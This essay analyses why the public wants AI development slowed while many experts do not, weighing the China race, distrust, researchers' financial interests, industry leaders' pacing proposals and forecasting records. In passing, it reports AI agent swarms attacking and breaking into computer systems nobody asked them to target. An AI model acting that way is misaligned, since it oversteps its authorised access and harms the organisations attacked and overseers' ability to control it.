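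Another reply is that a country with a large enough lead can slow down and stay ahead. American companies with a one-year lead, for example, could spend six months on safety. But many Americans don't think the United States is ahead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said they were about equal and 33% weren't sure.

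Racing may also be part of the danger. The specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought that practical efforts to reduce AI's risks would more than halve the chance of a catastrophe from competitive racing. If they are right, $r$ could be large for measures that reduce racing, though a slowdown by one side might not reduce it.

Some people reject the China argument without disputing $r$. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't see why Americans couldn't be "more humane about it" instead of copying a rival. Her view is about how a country should behave, so she could hold it even if she were certain that China would never slow down.

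Voters as a whole take the rivalry seriously but don't usually put it first. In a March 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked which was the bigger risk: letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, or strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead. Of those polled, 43% chose limited regulation and 33% chose strict regulation. Pew also found a difference by age, with 56% of Americans aged 65 and over saying it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 26% of those under 30.

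Even a slowdown that everybody joined might not reduce risk much. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay gives researchers more time to learn how to align AI with human aims, but also postpones any help superintelligence could give against other dangers, such as engineered diseases. On this view, delay tends to reduce total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the others. McAleese also mentions a "hardware overhang", in which computing power builds up while AI development is held back and then allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. He often favours moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

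The 2023 question had AI researchers assume that all projects would change speed equally, and about 65% still did not choose slower progress. If they took the assumption seriously, fear of China or of uncooperative firms can't explain their answers, although doubts like McAleese's could. The public's pace questions involve $r$ even less, since a person can think AI is moving too fast without believing that anyone could slow it down.

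## Testing distrust and financial interest

Distrust and financial interest could each widen the gap between public and expert opinion. The public may want AI slowed because it doesn't trust the companies that build AI or the governments meant to regulate them. Experts may resist slowing because they profit from fast progress. Either explanation could be true without the other, since people might distrust companies whose researchers give honest opinions, and researchers might be biased without the public noticing.

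### Confidence in companies and governments

In Pew's 2024 comparison, 59% of American adults and 55% of the AI experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Similarly, 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

Differences in distrust are too small to explain why the public wants AI slowed and experts don't. The public is only 4 points more distrustful of companies than experts are. Even if 90% of distrustful people and only 10% of trusting people wanted AI slowed, that difference would produce a gap of about 3 points in support for slowing (0.04 × 80). The 9-point difference in distrust of government would produce a gap of about 7 points. Both are much smaller than the gaps that matched questions have found.

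This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that distrust affects both groups in the same way. An AI researcher who distrusts a company can read its technical reports and test its model. Dana, the imaginary nurse, can only accept or reject the vendor's claim that the hospital's new system is safe. The same level of distrust could therefore have a much larger effect on people who can't check for themselves, and it could also lead them to discount experts' reassurances.

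Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest figure for any country surveyed. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and Labow reports that 31% approved of how President Trump was handling it. According to Ortutay and Sanders, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle the issue, and roughly three in ten of each thought neither party was.

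But many people who trust a party on AI think the technology is moving too fast. Since 64% of adults said "too fast" and 39% trusted neither party, at least a quarter must have said "too fast" without rejecting both parties.

### Trust and slowing in the same sample

Such totals can't show whether distrust makes people want AI slowed. In a February 2026 Pew survey, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and 59% had little or no confidence in AI companies. Anywhere from 22% to 59% could hold both views. If 22% did, distrustful people would be much less likely than others to think AI was advancing too quickly, and if 59% did, all distrustful people would think so.

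Bullock and colleagues' 2023 survey did measure trust and support for restrictions in the same people, and found that those who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions. To tell whether distrust has an effect of its own, a researcher could compare people who see the same amount of danger in AI, using an equation such as

$$S_i = \alpha + \beta D_i + \gamma R_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

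where $S_i$ is person $i$'s support for slowing, $D_i$ their distrust of companies and $R_i$ the risk they see. If $\beta$ is well above zero, distrustful people want more slowing even at the same perceived risk.

A $\beta$ near zero would be harder to interpret. Distrust might work by making AI seem more dangerous, for example if people expect a careless company to build an unsafe product. Holding perceived risk constant would then hide this effect. An experiment would avoid the problem. Pollsters could show everyone the same reassuring safety report, tell a random half that an AI company wrote it and the other half that a university did, and then ask everyone about the pace of AI. No poll discussed so far has done this.

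Distrust of government doesn't seem to reduce support for a slowdown in Britain, though it might be expected to, because somebody has to enforce one. In Diffusion's survey, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, yet 78% wanted it to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, so at least 58% must have held both views. They may think a poor regulator with legal powers is better than one without them, or they may be describing the regulator they would like rather than the one they expect.

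Ortutay and Sanders found an American example in Stephanie Stewart, the Utah science teacher who objected to copying China. She is frustrated that Trump opposes regulating AI, but doubts that the Democrats would do better, because "anyone back in Washington is weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves". For people like her, distrust of politicians is no reason to oppose rules, though it may make them less hopeful of getting any.

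### University and company researchers

If financial interest makes experts favour faster AI development, experts paid by AI companies should hold different views from those paid by universities. Their views do differ on trust. In Pew's 2024 survey, 60% of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The university experts were as distrustful as the general public.

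Company experts may have been defending their employers, or they may have known more about their employers' safeguards. They may also have chosen jobs that suited opinions they already held. Suppose 50 of 100 new graduates with doctorates in AI distrust AI companies. If 15 of the distrustful graduates and 25 of the others take company jobs, and the rest stay in universities, then 15 of the 40 company researchers (38%) are distrustful, as are 35 of the 60 university researchers (58%). That is almost exactly the difference Pew found, although nobody in the example changed their opinion after taking a job. To separate the effect of job choice from the effect of employment, a survey would have to question the same researchers before and after they changed jobs.

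Job choice can also make company staff more worried, as a group, than their colleagues elsewhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. In Field and colleagues' interviews, the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth in AI's abilities. That counts against the idea that a company salary leads people to play down what AI might do, although believing that AI will transform the world also makes an employer's product seem more important.

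The surveys of researchers allow a stricter test, because most of their respondents don't work for companies. In the University College London (UCL) survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and 9% of all respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Even if all of that 9% worked at universities or research organisations, they would make up only 12% of the respondents employed there. That August, 25% of the British public thought the risks outweighed the benefits. So the gap over risks and benefits would remain if the survey excluded company employees.

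The same arithmetic applies to a pause in research. In the study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 70% of respondents opposed a pause and 67% were academics. Assuming everyone answered the question, at least 55% of the academics (37 of every 67) must have opposed a pause, even if all the non-academics did too.

These bounds rule out company salaries as the main reason that researchers differ from the public, but they don't rule out other interests. A professor may consult for an AI company, own shares in one, or depend on one for computing power. Even professors without such ties have careers that become more important as AI does, and a pause in research would stop their work. This could affect their opinions much as being paid to favour speed would, and comparing universities with companies can't detect it.

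### Company leaders split over a slowdown

Since September 2026, several people who run AI companies have publicly asked for a slowdown in AI development. This counts against the simplest version of the financial-interest explanation, which predicts that they would oppose slowing most firmly because they have far more money at stake than any professor.

In June, Dario Amodei called for binding rules that would put frontier models through technical testing, as aeroplanes are. He went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked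 computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

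Amodei called for slowing AI development, not pausing it. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he called stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. His position therefore differs from that of the two thirds of Americans who tell pollsters they would support a temporary pause, though newspapers often put them on the same side.

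*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes how the reactions divided the industry. The last column of the table gives a commercial motive that a critic could suggest for each position, but these motives are guesses.

| Leader | Response to a coordinated slowdown | Possible commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed it | Equal limits would protect a company that is ahead |
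| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed; progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" | OpenAI would not have to bear the cost of extra safety work alone |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Agreed; suggested that competitors test one another's models | xAI would gain time and a look at its rivals' work |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct; had proposed an industry-funded standards body | Google could easily afford the fees |
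| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomed "deliberate pacing", but not under the control of a few companies | Microsoft would want a seat at the table |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Opposed it; each company should make its own models safe | Meta would keep its freedom to catch up |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Opposed it; no new laws needed | Slower development could mean fewer chip sales |

It is easy to find a financial interest for every row of the table, which is a reason to distrust the explanation. If interest can explain both support and opposition after the fact, it hasn't predicted either. Huang's position fits his interest most clearly, because Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train their models. Musk's position fits his interest well if the rules would hold back the market leaders, but poorly if they would protect them.

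Employees had made a milder request before their bosses made theirs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* that 1,134 laboratory staff signed the July statement about pacing. Many of them presumably own shares in their employers. But the signatories were self-selected, so the number doesn't show what the average employee thinks.

Trump rejected the idea within two days. He said that "whoever wins with AI wins", and the next day he called the danger a hoax. Congress didn't act either. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that its leaders said something should be done but had no firm plans. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) said the industry's warnings had met political intransigence.

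On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished. Companies on both sides of the industry signed the accord, including Zuckerberg's and Huang's, so it isn't evidence that the industry as a whole has come to support slowing.

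### Limits on how capable AI may become

On 30 November, OpenAI moved from general support to a proposal of its own. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that AI companies would agree on the limits together and would need safeguards in place before each step up.

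Such an agreement needs a way to measure capability. A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that really comes next at position $i$ in a text of $N$ words, then

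$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before going below it.

Perplexity doesn't capture everything that makes a model capable, though. Companies also improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

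The choice of measure therefore has commercial consequences. A limit on perplexity would be stricter for a company that improves its models mainly by training them on more text than for one that relies on reinforcement learning.

The form of the limit matters too. Amodei's September plan would limit the *rate* of progress, while OpenAI's would limit the *level* of capability. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. It would stay ahead if both could improve only at the same slow rate. But if both had to stop at the same level until they had better safeguards, the follower could catch up while the leader waited. So a limit on the level would probably put the leading company at a greater disadvantage. Real rules would be messier, and either company could have chosen its proposal for safety reasons alone.

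### The regulatory-capture objection

Critics of the leaders' proposals often accuse the leaders of seeking regulatory capture, or power over their own regulators. Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier.

Rules can also protect large companies that have no control over officials, because the cost of complying is partly fixed. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of it on them, while a rival with $100 million in revenue spends half. Sacks made roughly this accusation the day after Amodei's first essay appeared.

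Trump attacked the same proposals for the opposite reason. Garekar quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Strict rules could ruin the leading companies and weak ones could protect them from competition, but the same rules couldn't do both. Whether either objection holds therefore depends on details that the companies had mostly not yet settled.

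Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. He worries most about the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei models on bank supervisors. Bank supervisors' power comes from the law. Karpf argues that an evaluator working inside Anthropic would either earn an industry salary from the people who fund the industry, or earn a fraction of what the surrounding staff earn and then apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

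The same worry applies to the standards body that Hassabis proposed, since the industry would pay for it. It applies more strongly to agreements among the companies. Amodei asked for a waiver from antitrust law because competitors who agree to limit how fast they improve their products closely resemble a cartel, whatever their motives.

The self-interest of AI leaders isn't an argument against slowing AI, and people who agree that the leaders are self-interested can still disagree completely about what the government should do. Karpf thinks that a race among a few lightly regulated companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and wants the government to enforce the law and make companies pay for harm. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls it foolish of Trump to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Sacks cites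 the charge of regulatory capture to argue that companies can slow down by themselves.

The objection is also somewhat weaker if the rules apply only to the most advanced models, as they would under Amodei's plan. A small start-up would then face no extra costs until its models were nearly that advanced. The companies hurt would be the few rich enough to try to catch up, and they could afford an auditor.

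### How much the leaders' support reveals

When people argue against their own interests, we usually have more reason to believe them. Let $s$ be the probability, before hearing a leader speak, that the leader sincerely believes slowing is necessary. Let $a$ be the chance that a sincere leader calls for a slowdown, and $b$ the chance that an insincere one does. After the call, the probability of sincerity is

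$$\frac{as}{as + b(1-s)}.$$

This example assumes that a leader is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that a sincere leader would call for slowing AI development 60% of the time. If slowing would badly hurt the company, an insincere leader might make the call only 10% of the time, so the call raises the probability of sincerity to 86%. If the call brings good publicity and useful rules, an insincere leader might make it 50% of the time, and the probability rises only to 55%. Most of the argument about the leaders' motives is about $b$, the probability that an insincere leader would make the call.

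Amodei's essay suggests that $b$ isn't very small. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, a company gives up little by supporting it. Sacks added that companies face huge liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, which gives them a selfish reason to slow down. Zuckerberg cited the same liability to argue that companies don't need to coordinate. Anthropic may also have a business reason to want a predictable law, since in June the government used export controls to ban two of its models for a couple of weeks.

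Sacrifices are better evidence of a company's motives than essays. Anthropic let outside evaluators in before any law required it, and Amodei wrote in November that it had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though he is not a neutral judge of that. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu writes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay didn't mean going without money. Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed staff concerns about safety months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

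Karpf takes Anthropic's preparations to sell shares as proof that Amodei puts commercial ambition ahead of his fears, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". The company's draft prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus.

However, a company's failure to slow down on its own is weak evidence that its support for a slowdown is insincere. The owner of a fishing boat can sincerely support a catch limit for everybody and keep fishing until it applies, because stopping alone would cost a season's income and save few fish. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission to slow down. That would be a fair reply if the danger came only from a company's own models, but if it also comes from competitors' models, one company's restraint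 removes only part of it.

So the leaders' statements count against the claim that everyone who profits from AI wants it built as fast as possible. They are weak evidence about whether money affects the opinions of ordinary researchers, who have less to gain from favourable rules and no say in writing them. The campaign also won few allies. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the principles for legislation Amodei proposed in November, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

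### Polls before and after September

If the public listened to the leaders, the share saying "too fast" should have risen after 12 September. It was 63% in Pew's February poll, 71% in YouGov's May poll and 64% in AP-NORC's poll, which began twelve days after Amodei's essay. If these polls are treated as a single series, opinion appears to have turned against AI in the spring and then softened just as the people building it raised the alarm.

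The three pollsters asked different questions, and whether the "too fast" share rose or fell from Pew to AP-NORC depends on how one treats the undecided. With them included, the share rose by 1 point, but the margin of error on that difference is about 3.3 points (the square root of 1.6² + 2.9²), so the rise could easily be chance. Without them, the share fell by about 10 points, some or all of which could come from AP-NORC's narrower question about AI in the United States.

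Trump's rejection of the call may also have hidden the call's effect, if he made Republicans less worried while the company leaders made Democrats more worried.

Even if opinion did not change between August and September, the reason would be unclear. People might have ignored the leaders because they distrust them. But most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast, and those who held that view in August would give the same answer in September if they agreed with Amodei.

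## Testing which group forecasts better

Researchers can score the beliefs behind a person's wish to slow AI, such as how soon AI will manage some task or how likely it is to injure a patient, but not the wish itself, because it isn't a forecast. People with the same beliefs may still want AI to develop at different speeds, so the group that forecasts better doesn't necessarily favor the better policy.

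### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened. For $N$ resolved events,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

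Suppose an engineer and a teacher forecast three events.

| Event | Happened? | Engineer | Squared error | Teacher | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a hard coding test | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
| AI solves a famous maths problem | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.64 |
| AI pushes unemployment above 8% | No | 50% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | | 0.15 | | 0.30 |

The engineer wins only because two of the three questions were about what AI can do. The teacher was much closer on unemployment, and would have won if most of the questions had been like that one.

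Three events are also far too few. If the things someone calls 70% likely happen 60% of the time, it takes about 90 such forecasts to measure that 60% with a margin of error of 10 points. Few people have made 90 checkable forecasts about AI.

The public's combined judgement is respectable on ordinary questions about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports results from ForecastBench, which compares how well AI models and people predict real events. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in past forecasting contests, had a Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better. In an earlier round, the public's median forecast ranked second, behind the superforecasters. A typical member of the public would do worse, because taking the median cancels out many individual mistakes.

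### Experts, superforecasters and a friendly public

The most useful comparison on AI comes from a panel that the same institute has surveyed since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts chosen for their prominence: highly cited computer scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. On many questions, respondents give a median forecast and a range, and explain their reasons. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

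On most questions, the experts expected faster progress than the public did. By late 2026, some of the answers were out of date. In the table, the outcomes for mathematics and work come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and the figures for software tasks come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

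| Forecast | Public | Experts | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 50% | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 10% | 18% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |

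Both groups underestimated progress in mathematics, the experts by 19 points and the public by 44, with four years left until the forecast date. Their software forecasts hardly differed, and AI had passed the public's figure before the survey closed. The groups differed much more on when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The public's median answer was 2037, the experts' 2030 and the superforecasters' 2028. The longest tasks AI could complete at that rate doubled from 1.5 hours to 3.1 during the three weeks of the survey, so the public in effect expected the increase from there to eight hours to take another eleven years.

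Experts have also made some poor forecasts. At the end of 2025, they expected the best score on the hard section of a coding benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. It solved only five of the 15 problems, so luck may have helped.

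Todd scored these and other forecasts in October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. Experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also found his own forecasts too slow, though he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. The ranking covers about 18 months of unusually fast AI progress, so someone who always predicts rapid progress would score well in it but might score badly in the next period.

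A different group forecast 2025 benchmark scores well but was much less accurate on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people, mostly with junior experience in AI, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

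The panel's public sample is large, but it may not represent the public's views on AI. It consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier research, weighted to resemble the American population. In spring 2026, 42% of them expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public in Pew's 2024 survey. The share of experts who expected this was nearly the same in both studies (57.5% and 56%), so a general change in mood probably doesn't explain the difference. The members of the public whose forecasts the institute is scoring seem much more positive about AI than the people who tell pollsters that it is moving too fast.

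Carelessness probably doesn't explain why the public forecasts slower progress. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other.

### A maths prize that came 28 years early

Surveys of AI researchers provide a longer record. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the predictions after ChatGPT appeared and found that, overall, the researchers had been "just right" about the speed of progress.

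AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 39 tasks. Researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further for a particular use). Coding agents could do both by 2026, so these forecasts were somewhat cautious but would not have badly misled anyone who relied on them.

Mathematics was different. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a follow-up survey in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving an unsolved Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

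The public didn't foresee this either. In late summer 2025, the experts on the institute's panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, such a problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. The public and the superforecasters gave similar figures, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

A 10% forecast for an event that happens has a squared error of 0.81. One such miss doesn't prove bad calibration, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Some of the low forecasts also partly reflected the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publishing a solution and awarding the prize.

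Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within "a year or year and a half" of solving one of the problems. Those who gave low probabilities tended to dismiss company announcements, and one quoted the Clay institute's president, who thought AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. A rival company published the solution 20 months after the DeepMind statement. Discounting a forecast because of the speaker's commercial interest made people less accurate here, though it is usually sensible.

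### The 2022 tournament

The institute had already compared experts and superforecasters in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked first alone and then in teams, and the organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. After months of argument, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%.

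By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these questions. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This would put a typical member of that sample at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

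That result is evidence against the idea that the public is better calibrated, but only some of the questions were about AI. Many of the others were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that hardly changed, so anyone inclined to expect dramatic events would score badly. Simple rules such as "nothing will change" did better than the individual experts and superforecasters. The members of the public had probably also spent much less time on the questions than people who debated them for months.

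On AI itself, the experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, as the table shows.

| What AI achieved | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

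If each row were a yes-or-no event, the experts' Brier score would be about 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, both far worse than always answering 50%. These scores exaggerate how badly both groups did, because a benchmark can end on many scores and nobody should put a high probability on any one of them. But the experts did better than the superforecasters in every row. A year after the gold-level result, several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

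The same participants were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected facilities that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, but they captured only 0.01 million. A general doubt about new technology therefore doesn't explain why the participants underestimated AI.

### Expecting slow progress and still finding it too fast

In the panel, the public forecast slower AI progress than the experts did, and AI then advanced faster than either group expected. The public's wish to slow AI is therefore poorly explained by overestimating the speed of progress. It is also poorly explained by better forecasting, at least on speed, where the public has been less accurate than the experts.

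Correcting the public's forecasts could change its opinion in either direction. People who learn that AI is improving faster than they thought may see more reason to slow it, because schools, courts and hospitals will have less time to adapt. Or they may realise that it could bring medical advances sooner, and become less willing to wait. Someone can also underestimate next year's models and still be right that AI is moving too fast for their workplace.

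The sample limits this argument because the panel's public is rather friendly to AI. Americans who are alarmed about AI may expect much faster progress than the panel's public does. A pollster could find out by asking people who say AI development is moving "too fast" to forecast a few benchmarks, but no survey discussed so far has done this.

### What has happened so far about harm

The public's forecasts of harm from AI could be accurate even if its forecasts of how fast AI will advance are wrong. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public for the probability that by the end of 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

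This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if the public exaggerated AI's dangers. It can still be consistent with the poll by *The Argument* in which 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, because half of a group can put the chance of a much smaller disaster below 35% while a quarter expect extinction. The panel's sample is also more favorable to AI, and people choose more carefully when they have to give a number than when they pick "likely" from a list.

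It may be a long time before anyone knows which group was right. The experts gave such an event a 62% chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, a 25% chance of coming by 2031. That makes the overall chance by 2031 about 16%, so even by the experts' estimates, it probably won't happen by then.

The main events of 2026 relevant to harm from AI are unauthorised attacks by AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps), such as the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. These attacks support a fear that both researchers and members of the public had already expressed, that people may fail to control AI.

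But neither group seems to have forecast how likely such an attack was in 2026, and one can't compute a Brier score from statements of concern. The attack also seems to have fallen far short of 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, so it leaves the panel's question open. A count of incidents alone can't show whether harm is rising, because the count also depends on how many agents are running and how much their makers choose to disclose.

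Forecasts might be hard to score even after a real disaster, because judges may disagree about whether AI "drove" the deaths. The panel most often expected a disaster to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. In all these settings, AI works alongside older software and human decision-makers.

Another near miss shows how much the exact terms of a question matter. In the same survey, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count this because the models had already been released.

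The nearest thing to a scored forecast of danger comes from the 421 people in Epoch AI's study. They gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models during 2025, and the three ratings that the company kept all went up:

| Risk area | Median forecast of a rise | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | 0.49 |
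| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.12 |

The average is about 0.26, slightly worse than the score for always answering 50%. Three quarters of these forecasters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. They underestimated how soon a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, although they might have been expected to err towards alarm. However, the ratings describe what a model could help someone do, not what anyone has done with it, and three questions are a very small test.

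The public's clearest predictions of harm are about job losses. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and that none has appeared. But American workers' forecasts of losing their own jobs to AI extend to March 2028, and the answer to Pew's question about whether there would be fewer jobs won't be known until 2044.

Hiring data may show sooner which group forecasts better. In late 2025, about 7% of new recruits at the 15 largest technology companies had a year's experience or less, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The panel's experts expected the share to stay near 7% through 2040. If it does, their forecast will have been accurate, but economists will still have to work out how much of the fall was due to AI rather than ordinary cost-cutting.

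Cybercrime forecasts can be checked sooner. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. Experts forecast losses of $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The two forecasts are close enough that a rise in ordinary fraud could hide the difference.

### Why catastrophes leave no record

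The tournament's 0.38% and 3% are probabilities of something that can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to score it. Survival wouldn't settle the matter either. If humanity reaches 2100, the superforecasters' squared error will be about 0.00001 and the experts' 0.0009. A person who had no idea in 2022 which group to believe should then lean towards the superforecasters by a ratio of only

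$$\frac{1-0.0038}{1-0.03} \approx 1.03.$$

Rejecting the 3% forecast with any confidence would require about a hundred separate centuries without an extinction, since $0.97^{100}$ is just under 5%. Forecasters of rain or elections can compare their predictions with about that many outcomes within a few years.

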